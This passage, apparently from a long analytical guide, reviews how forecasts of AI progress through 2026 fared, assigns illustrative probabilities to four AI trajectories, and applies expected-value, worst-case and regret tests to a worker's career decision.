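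Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI said they were satisfied that the company's model had proved Yang–Mills theory mathematically sound. Physicists use the theory to describe fundamental forces. The five had checked that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right question, but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not published. The proof covers only half of the Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", is still open.

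Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. The two articles may describe different checks, since Lean, the proof-checking software, can confirm that code proves a statement without showing that the statement is the right one. James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times he was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct. A second paper, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed with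 no outside force, but it depends on a numerical certificate that they have not released.

A forecast of 2054 now looks wrong by decades, and it would still look wrong if several of these claims failed. But a question that required formal acceptance of a solution would remain open, because Todd expects acceptance to take up to several years. Forecasters who agree about what happened in 2026 could therefore score the question differently, depending on whether they require formal acceptance.

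### How *AI 2027* has done

Very few forecasters publish a detailed scenario and then grade it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depicts AI systems automating AI research and becoming superhuman during 2027. The group later reviewed its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later update from the group that raised the figure to between 70% and 90%.

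Small differences in pace shift the scenario's later dates by months. December 2027 is 32 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 90% of the scenario's pace, the events it describes for that month would happen around March 2028, at 70% around February 2029, and at 65% around May 2029. These dates assume that the percentage stays constant, which it may not, because the scenario's later chapters depend on AI speeding up research.

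In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts (the mode) and that their medians were somewhat later, though critics often treat 2027 as the date they expected. Because such forecasts have a long tail of later dates, events will probably move more slowly than a story set in the modal year, even if the forecast behind it is sound. Progress at 70–90% of the story's pace is therefore close to what the group should have expected. The group updated its dates again in November 2026, and thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they moved earlier.

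The average also hides errors in both directions. A scenario can underestimate how much customers will pay for AI while overestimating how much work they can hand over to it unchecked. This one predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Naam argues that the scenario, like extrapolations from METR's chart, overstated AI's progress on real work inside OpenAI.

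### Forecasts that ran too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the best-known misses. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, it marked four as wrong. That share is a poor estimate of how often forecasters overshoot, because the site focuses on the "loudest" predictions. Its short labels also leave out qualifications that change how some forecasts should count.

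In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. The label omits his "may". Saying that an event may happen gives it an unstated probability, which a single failure can't refute. Still, the prediction about companies' output was clearly too early, since as late as August 2026 McKinsey found no rise in the share of firms reporting an effect on earnings. Kokotajlo and colleagues did better in April 2025, when they described that year's agents as impressive but unreliable and slow to be widely adopted, with coding and research as the exceptions.

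Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he did not make clear whose code he meant. The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026), so by that measure his forecast was at least eight months too early. Elon Musk posted in March 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. He did not specify a test, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose one.

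Grading can also go wrong, as it did with the oldest miss on the list. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. His advice was bad, and the Ledger counts the forecast as wrong because AI did not displace radiologists. But the forecast was about how well software would read scans, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure.

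Todd suggests that when an executive says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. This correction fits the Amodei forecast reasonably well. Nobody has tested it on longer forecasts, so it would be risky to turn an executive's "three years" into "three to nine".

Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by late 2026, and there has been none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right and asks why the growth and job losses have not followed. His question is fair, but it was easy to forecast that the economy would change little in 18 months. In the 2022 tournament, an algorithm that always predicted no change also beat most individual forecasters, partly because many of the variables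 moved slowly.

### Why the forecasts missed

Todd attributes his errors mainly to expecting progress to fall back towards its older, slower trend. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two. For METR's time horizons, a doubling time of seven months gives sixfold growth over 18 months, and a doubling time of 131 days gives 18-fold growth. A forecast halfway between them, counted in doublings, gives tenfold growth, which is too low by nearly half if the faster trend continues. The midpoint was a sensible forecast when the two trends seemed equally likely, but it was a mistake to report it without a range wide enough to include the faster trend.

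People also misread percentage scores. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the number of problems solved. Scores can't keep doubling near 100%, so a better measure is the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share failed. If progress is steady, the odds grow by the same factor each year, and the score rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top.

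FrontierMath shows both the value of this method and its main weakness. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, or odds of 0.69. Measured from the 2% that models scored before o3, the odds had risen 34-fold in a year, and another such year would take the score to 96%. Measured from o3's 24%, the odds had only doubled, and the forecast for the end of 2026 is 60%. Starting from o3 instead of the models before it therefore lowers the forecast by 36 percentage points. The reported 94% is close to the higher forecast, but a forecaster at the end of 2025 had no good way to know which starting point to use.

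Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, show how hard short-range AI forecasting is. They made a good forecast in July 2025 in *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, where they thought 2026 was the most likely year and gave a 57% chance that AI would reach that score by the end of it. But in May 2026, traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4% chance that AI would score 90% or more on the hardest problems by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, on a version of the test that Epoch AI had corrected in June.

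The third cause is that forecasters confuse what AI can do with the effects it will have, which makes some forecasts too high and others too low. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected public concern to jump because AI would disrupt the job market. Capability rose about as fast as they expected, but the disruption did not happen. Revenue, however, was nearly twice the median forecast. Revenue, jobs and public opinion change at different speeds as AI improves, so a forecaster needs separate evidence about each.

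Todd made a different kind of mistake about mathematics. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. His caution about what a benchmark measures was reasonable and would have improved forecasts about ordinary office work, but it made his mathematics forecast worse. Software can check mathematical proofs, which may be why success on the benchmark carried over so quickly to research.

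### How much to correct for

The many earlier forecasts that proved too slow are a reason to make new ones faster, but by less than their number suggests, because the misses are not independent. The same few models set the records in mathematics, programming and hacking, and the same change in training probably improved all of those results. If n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they contain roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. If each forecast were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, 20 independent forecasts would all be too slow about one time in a million, but two would both be too slow one time in four.

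Scoring forecasts before their target dates also exposes almost only those that were too slow, because a forecast that is too fast cannot be proved wrong until its date arrives. Todd's forecast of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 already looks too slow, because the score nearly reached that level in 2026. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may yet prove too high.

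Accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 2022 tournament's settled questions and beliefs about long-term risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AGI was right that growing computing power would drive progress, but its central date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. That judgment rests on newer forecasts, since AGI has not arrived, but it suggests that being right about what drives progress is not enough to get the date right.

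Sarma and colleagues note that the field still has too few settled forecasts to measure calibration, meaning whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. AI systems also tend to reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, after which those benchmarks can't measure how far a forecast fell short.

The evidence justifies starting from the recent trend on tasks that software can check, and leaving much more room above the median than forecasters did in 2025. It also justifies combining several people's forecasts, since the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was far more accurate than the typical individual's. For GDP and total employment, there is no record of underestimates to correct. Where there is one, a forecaster should correct for it only once. The illustrative median of 400 hours for METR's 80% time horizon in December 2028 already reflects something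 close to the faster recent trend, so raising it again because past forecasts underestimated progress would count the same evidence twice.

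## Giving the scenarios probabilities

People who build AI scenarios disagree about whether to attach probabilities to them. The British Government Office for Science does not assess how likely its scenarios are, and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. Many forecasters reply that people already weight the possible futures whenever they choose between plans, so they should write the weights down where others can challenge them.

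### Whether to use numbers

The forecasters' argument is right up to a point, but a choice implies only a rough limit on one probability, not a full set of weights. Suppose a ministry can spend £10 million on a contingency plan that would save it £100 million if AI progress accelerates, and nothing otherwise. If it cares only about average cost, it should buy the plan when the chance of acceleration is above 10%. If it turns the plan down, it is acting as if the chance were lower. But you can't tell from its refusal whether it believes the chance is 2% or 8%, and a ministry that particularly fears large losses might buy the plan at 5%.

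Sarma and colleagues compare AI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. This approach makes sense when preparation costs little compared with the possible loss, because the plan is worth having whether the probability is 5% or 50%. It is less useful to a research funder who has to divide a fixed budget between preparing for a stall and preparing for acceleration. Knowing that both are plausible gives the funder no reason to spend more on one than the other.

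The Government Office for Science has a good reason to withhold probabilities from its scenarios, because they overlap. Its broader argument against probabilities is weaker, since a probability can express uncertainty without resolving it. The office also judges likelihood in words. One of its key findings is that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously", and one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%.

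Readers may mistake a judgement of 21% for a measurement, but giving the number with a warning is better than leaving it out. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, tried to combine the two approaches by writing four scenarios for 2030 and then forecasting related risks and policies. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* warns readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

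### What forecasters expect now

The published forecasts closest to the four trajectories come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked several groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

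| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The answers behind these averages varied widely. Among people working at AI companies and policy institutes, the middle half of the answers for slow progress ran from 16.5% to 60%.

An earlier survey reported a higher figure for rapid progress, but its question was different. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave figures of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which the institute first described as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress.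 An expert certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would give it no chance of being the most popular answer. The institute agreed to correct its wording, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The institute's highlights from the two later rounds, which ran until July, include forecasts of what would follow from slow or rapid progress, but no new probabilities for the scenarios.

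Metaculus's community median for AGI, about 2033 in early 2026, was much earlier. The AI Futures Project's dates are earlier still, but they are for a different milestone. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast when AI would be an "automated coder", so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier. In November, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo saying that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of research feedback, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. The magazine adds that even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, most expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

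Sceptics tend to question how far current methods can go, and seldom give dates. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. Toby Ord has argued that further gains from reinforcement learning require steeply rising amounts of computing power, which would slow progress. Gary Marcus strongly doubts that AGI will arrive within three years, but the newsletter *AI Forecasting* quotes him as adding, "I can't absolutely promise you it won't happen in 10."

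### Which disagreements remain

These forecasts differ partly because they rest on different assumptions. The expert panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, but both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks only 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chances fall to about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance passes 50% in about 2057. These adjusted figures are rough because they combine median answers that may come from different people.

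That 20% seems inconsistent with the panel's earlier figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030. Rapid progress should be harder to reach than AGI because only rapid progress includes capable robots, yet it got a higher figure for a date nine years earlier. The panel's views may have changed between the surveys, but the earlier question's wording probably explains most of the difference. A panelist can choose "rapid" as the best match even if AI falls well short of the full description, as long as "moderate" fits worse. For the same reason, "slow" covers every outcome slower than the one described, including a stall.

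The 22-year gap between Kokotajlo's 2028 and the panel's 2050 also comes largely from different definitions. Kokotajlo's date concerns software engineering at one company, while the panel's concerns every desk occupation. A system counts as an automated coder if it is worth more to the company than all its engineers, even if it doesn't do all the coding. OpenAI's research staff would typically have given up only 40% of their team to keep their coding agents, which suggests that the agents were still well short of that standard.

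The forecasts still differ somewhat after these adjustments. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which resembles the panel's AGI. Kokotajlo's comment about 2027 implies that he expects such AI within a few years, while the panel thinks it will probably take decades. They disagree mainly about research feedback, and in particular about whether AI that can do the coding would soon learn to do everything else.

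The sceptics' views are easier to reconcile with the surveys, and none of the three requires progress to stall. If LeCun is right, language models alone will not produce acceleration, but they could still learn to do month-long computer tasks within limits that people set, which is the OECD's "continued progress" scenario. Ord's argument mainly affects the relative probabilities of continued and slower progress. Marcus's comment is compatible with the 12.6% probability that superforecasters gave to rapid progress by 2030.

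### Building the tree

The date in the running example is the end of 2029. The questions below, answered in order up to the first "yes", separate the four trajectories. Systems that companies use internally count too, because the best ones may not be on sale.

| Question about 31 December 2029 | Trajectory if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Can AI do cognitive work at or above human level in most professions, and revise its goals when circumstances change? | Acceleration |
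| Can AI complete many professional computer tasks that take people a month? | Continued progress |
| Is AI clearly better at tasks lasting several days than the best systems of December 2026? | Slower progress |
| None of the above | Stall |

The descriptions still need a named test or panel to decide what counts as "most", "many" and "clearly". Their order matters because a system that meets the first would usually meet the next two as well.

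The first branch of the tree separates acceleration from everything else, and the running example gives acceleration 30%. A forecaster can check this number by splitting it into steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that companies can keep expanding their computing power through 2028. If they do, there is a 50% chance that AI will carry out nearly all AI research at one leading company by mid-2029. If both happen, there is a 70% chance that AI will reach the acceleration boundary by the end of that year. Multiplying the three gives 28%. The forecaster then adds 2% for routes that skip one of these steps, such as a new method that needs little computing power, which brings the total to 30%.

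All these figures are illustrative, and the 50% is the easiest to dispute. It may be too high, because mid-2029 is halfway between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians for automated coding, and automating all of AI research is harder. The group's later updates support the 50%, but OpenAI's report of only a small rise in its own pace of progress is evidence against it.

In the example, if acceleration doesn't happen, continued progress has a 60% probability, slower progress 30% and a stall 10%. Multiplying each by the 70% chance of no acceleration gives its final weight.

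| Trajectory | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | first branch | 30% |
| Continued progress | 70% × 60% | 42% |
| Slower progress | 70% × 30% | 21% |
| Stall | 70% × 10% | 7% |

Continued progress gets the largest share because it only requires existing trends to persist. At METR's long-run pace, the 80% time horizon for software would reach a working month in September 2029. That is just soon enough to count as continued progress, so even a mild slowdown could make the outcome slower progress instead. A stall gets only 10% because companies have already begun building much of the equipment for the models of 2028.

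The 30% weight for acceleration is more than double the economists' 14% and the superforecasters' 12.6%, even though their deadline was a year later. Some of the difference is justified because their rapid scenario requires capable robots, and the survey closed before most of the 2026 evidence on AI-assisted research appeared. Todd also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. Still, a forecaster who trusts the surveys more could reasonably choose 15%, and one who agrees with Kokotajlo about 2027 would choose well over 50%.

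### Combining several judges

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even an honest range from one expert therefore misses much of the uncertainty, so it helps to ask several people. They should write down their answers before they talk so that the first confident speaker doesn't influence the rest.

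The answers of three invented judges show why the method of combining them matters.

| | Acceleration | Continued | Slower | Stall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Judge B | 20% | 60% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Judge C | 60% | 24% | 11% | 5% | 100% |
| Average | 30% | 38% | 22% | 10% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 70% |

Averages add up to 100% if every judge's answers do, but medians may not. Dividing each median by their sum, 70%, makes them add up to 100% and gives 29%, 43%, 21% and 7%. Karger and colleagues averaged the scenario probabilities but used medians for quantities such as economic growth, where one extreme answer could distort an average. They also checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100%, and asked people to revise forecasts that failed their checks.

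Adding more judges doesn't always help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, using a score on which zero means equal performance. The team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, a virtual tie, while the team of all 274 scored −12.08. A few judges with good records are therefore likely to do better than a large group without such records.

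AI programs are now a cheap source of extra opinions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, in August 2026. But the second branch of the tree is a conditional question about what will happen if acceleration doesn't occur. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI programs did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Until newer tests show improvement, people should check the programs' answers to that question with particular care.

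### How descriptions distort probabilities

People give an outcome a higher probability when its description lists more of the ways it could happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Students who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Naming the diseases made students think of possibilities that the phrase "natural causes" had left vague.

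The same effect could push the probability of acceleration in either direction. A team that lists an American breakthrough, a Chinese one and a new training method as separate routes will probably give acceleration too high a probability. A team that starts with four scenarios may give it too low a probability, because the other three all describe futures without acceleration. Asking first whether acceleration will happen avoids the second problem. It also helps to have some people estimate the overall probability of acceleration and others the probability of each route, and then find out why the totals differ.

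Writing scenarios can inflate probabilities too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts on Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios for those countries. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among experts who readily considered many points of view, although they were usually the better forecasters. They could imagine how each future might come about, and raised its probability without lowering those of the others enough.

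A team that reads four vivid stories might give acceleration 45%, continued progress 50%, slower progress 35% and a stall 15%, a total of 145%. Dividing each by 1.45 gives 31%, 34%, 24% and 10%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding, but the most vivid story may still have too large a share. A team should therefore record its probabilities before writing the scenarios and again afterwards, and accept a change only if someone can name the fact or argument that caused it.

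### When the first branch changes

If the chance of acceleration changes and the 60/30/10 split stays the same, the other weights shrink or grow in proportion.

| Acceleration | Continued progress | Slower progress | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 51% | 25.5% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 42% | 21% | 7% |
| 45% | 33% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 24% | 12% | 4% |

Raising the probability of acceleration by 10 points lowers continued progress by six points, slower progress by three and a stall by one. Acceleration becomes the most likely trajectory once its probability passes 37.5%, a little above the example's 30%. Two people who disagree modestly about research feedback could therefore name different trajectories as most likely, even though their probabilities for each trajectory are similar.

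The split among the other three scenarios should stay the same only if the reason for changing the probability of acceleration doesn't affect it. Suppose a forecaster cuts acceleration to 15% after learning that AI-run experiments take too long to speed up research much. Ordinary progress could continue, so 60/30/10 may still be right. If the reason is that investors have stopped paying for data centres, slower progress and a stall both become more likely. A split of 40/40/20, for example, would give continued progress 34%, slower progress 34% and a stall 17%, double the figure in the table.

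How much the weights matter also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected annual economic growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029, and 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. If these medians behave like averages, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 30% would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the growth forecast. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

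For extreme risks, the same change in weights has a much larger effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If moderate progress carried the same risk as slow progress, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 30% would increase the overall risk by around 70%, from about 0.21% to 0.36%.

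## Testing whether a decision holds across the scenarios

Once the four trajectories have probabilities, a person can score each option under each trajectory and compare the results. For instance, an office worker planning the next three years at the end of 2026 might have three options. She could specialise in routine work that AI already partly does, such as checking standard contracts. She could build broad expertise and learn to direct AI systems well. Or she could stake everything on the next two years, for example by spending her savings on a business that will succeed only if AI improves very fast.

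The scores below are illustrative, and higher is better. The weights come from the previous section.

| | Stall (7%) | Slower (21%) | Continued (42%) | Acceleration (30%) | Expected value | Worst score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine specialism | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.96 | 1 | 7 |
| Broad expertise | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.03 | 4 | 4 |
| Two-year bet | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4.99 | 1 | 7 |

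### Expected value, worst case and regret

The expected value is the average score, weighted by probability. For broad expertise, it is 0.07 × 6 + 0.21 × 7 + 0.42 × 7 + 0.30 × 4 = 6.03. This test needs probabilities the person is willing to act on and a scale on which each point is worth the same, so that going from 1 to 2 matters as much as going from 7 to 8. Someone with children and no savings might find the worst outcomes of the two-year bet much more damaging than a score of 1 implies, and if so should lower the score before averaging.

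A second test is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. That option is broad expertise, which never scores below 4, while each of the others can fall to 1. The test suits someone who must avoid a bad result, but it leaves out how well each option does outside its worst scenario.

The third test uses regret, the gap between an option's score in a scenario and the best score available there:

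regret = best score in the scenario − score of the chosen option

In a stall, the best score is 8, so broad expertise has a regret of 2. Its regret is zero under slower and continued progress and 4 under acceleration. The test picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best-known statement of this rule is in Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), which credits the underlying theory to the statistician Abraham Wald. Savage used the term "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional a word, but "regret" became the usual term.

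All three tests favour broad expertise here, but they often give different results. The reasons for the differences help in deciding which test to trust.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose one job scores 3 whether AI stalls or accelerates, and another scores 2 if AI stalls and 9 if it accelerates. The first job is better by the worst-case test, because its lowest score is 3 and the second job's is 2. The second is better by the regret test, which compares how far each job could fall short of the better choice in a scenario. The second job falls short by at most 1 point, and the first by as many as 6.

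An example that Savage takes from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann shows that the worst-case test can make people ignore evidence. A person watches many tosses of a possibly biased coin, then forecasts the next toss by naming a number between 0 and 1. The fine is the square of the difference between that number and the result, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A forecast of 1/2 always brings a fine of 1/4, and every other forecast risks a larger one. Someone minimising the worst fine would therefore still say 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row. Under the regret test, which leaves out the part of the fine that nobody could have avoided, the person does better by using the tosses.

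Minimizing maximum regret also has a flaw, which is that adding an option the rule rejects can change the choice among the others. Suppose the office worker could also take a gamble that scores 13 under acceleration and nothing otherwise. Its maximum regret is 8, so she would not choose it. But it raises the best score under acceleration from 8 to 13, which raises the maximum regret of broad expertise from 4 to 9. The two-year bet's maximum regret stays at 7, so the bet now has the lowest maximum regret, although the scores of both options are unchanged. Savage discusses this objection, which he credits to Herman Chernoff, and compares such a choice to that of a shopper who switches to duck on learning that the butcher also sells geese. He concludes that the regret rule is only a rule of thumb for people who are too vague about the probabilities to use them.

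The expected value doesn't have this fault, but it depends on the weights. If the office worker gave acceleration a 60% chance and kept the other weights in proportion, the two-year bet would have an expected value of 6.28 and broad expertise 5.16. The two cautious tests would still pick broad expertise, even if she gave acceleration a 99% chance. Ignoring a probability that extreme makes little sense. The cautious tests are more useful when people's probabilities differ widely and nobody can show whose are better founded.

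The tests also lead to different conclusions about dividing one's effort. If scores combine in proportion to the time spent, the office worker could cut her maximum regret from 4 to about 3.1 by putting two-ninths of her time into the bet and the rest into broad expertise. This would also lower her expected value from 6.03 to about 5.8, because a weighted average of two options can't exceed the better one. In practice, the scores may not combine this way. A business that needs her full attention may earn nothing from two-ninths of it, whereas she may learn most of what she needs from a day a week with an unfamiliar AI tool.

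### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, uses regret in a different way. Its method, robust decision making, starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. A computer generates many plausible futures, and analysts search for those in which the plan has high regret. They then describe what those futures have in common, change the plan to deal with them and search again. A plan is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and for people with different values.

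Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as using computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions. The method doesn't require agreement on probabilities at the start, but it assumes analysts can generate a varied enough set of futures and calculate how the plan would do in each. Analysts can introduce probabilities at the end, when few uncertainties remain. It is then useful to ask how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

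For the office worker, the answer is a crossover probability, which takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the probability of acceleration. The other three trajectories keep their proportions, so if acceleration doesn't happen, a stall has a 10% chance, slower progress 30% and continued progress 60%. In that case, broad expertise scores 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.9 on average, and the two-year bet scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.7. Including acceleration, the expected values are:

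broad expertise = 6.9(1 − p) + 4p = 6.9 − 2.9p

two-year bet = 3.7(1 − p) + 8p = 3.7 + 4.3p

The two options are equal when 3.2 = 7.2p, so the bet is better when p is above about 44%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress about a 13% chance, and the running example uses 30% for acceleration. Both figures are below 44%, so the office worker can make the same choice without deciding which is right. She would have to decide between 30% and 60%, because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

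The crossover moves a little if the other weights change. For example, the crossover would be 49% if the remaining probability were split 40/40/20 between continued progress, slower progress and a stall. If the other three trajectories keep their proportions, the routine specialism overtakes broad expertise only when the chance of a stall passes 63%.

The scores can be wrong too, so a proper search varies both the scores and the probabilities. The table changes only the score for broad expertise under acceleration.

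| Score of broad expertise under acceleration | Probability of acceleration at which the bet overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 6 | 62% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 0 | 29% |

If the probability of acceleration is 30%, as in the example, broad expertise loses to the bet only if it scores less than about 0.5 under acceleration. It would score that low if AI systems no longer needed people to direct them and employers valued nothing else the office worker knew. She should therefore focus on which skills would still be valuable in that future, which the next section covers. This will help her more than moving her probability of acceleration from 30% to 33%.

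A robust plan doesn't suit everyone. The RAND book gives the example of entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for great wealth and who count a missed opportunity as failure. They would reject a plan that does acceptably in every scenario but never spectacularly. People who do want robustness can measure it in different ways, so anyone who calls a plan robust should say which measure they used. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework for working out when the measures agree, tested on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands.

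### What waiting is worth

Waiting helps only if the person would learn something that could change the choice. The table gives an upper limit on the value of that knowledge. If the office worker could find out the trajectory before choosing, she would take the routine specialism in a stall, broad expertise under slower or continued progress, and the bet under acceleration. Her expected score would be 0.07 × 8 + 0.21 × 7 + 0.42 × 7 + 0.30 × 8 = 7.37, which is 1.34 more than she gets by choosing broad expertise now. If the delay itself would take more than 1.34 points off her expected score, she shouldn't wait even for perfect information.

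Learning only whether acceleration will happen would be worth 1.20 points, about 90% of the total. Evidence that distinguishes slower progress from continued progress is worth nothing for this choice, because broad expertise is best in both cases.

The same calculation should include the cost of gathering evidence. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) defines the risk of a procedure as the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of the observations. Wald also notes that making one observation at a time can take so long that the result is almost worthless, as in farming experiments that need a whole season. Someone unsure which of two kinds of AI work suits her should therefore try both in the same few months, if she can, instead of spending a year on each in turn.

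How long to wait also depends on how easily the choice can be undone. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a course is the wrong one, and leaving it would waste three months. Enrolling now would waste 1.2 months on average, so waiting more than about five weeks to be certain would lose more time than it saves. If the wrong choice would waste five years, choosing now would waste two years on average, and a year's wait is worthwhile provided it would settle the question. People should therefore make reversible choices quickly and save long deliberation for those that are hard to undo, such as giving up a professional licence or signing a ten-year lease.

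Delay does more harm than mistaken preparation when protection takes longer to build than the danger takes to arrive. A ministry that starts a two-year contingency plan after acceleration has begun may finish it too late to protect anything. Sarma and colleagues give the usual argument for preparing early, which is that being unprepared for advanced AI could be disastrous, whereas preparing too soon leaves a government with skilled staff and testing facilities it can use anyway. They also give the objections that preparation takes money and attention from present problems, that badly designed rules can stop useful work without anyone being able to measure the loss, and that a distant catastrophe can seem to justify almost any amount of spending. The argument for preparing early is strong when the preparations would be useful in every scenario. For anything else, its supporters need to estimate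 the harm from mistaken preparation as well as from delay.

### Committing in stages

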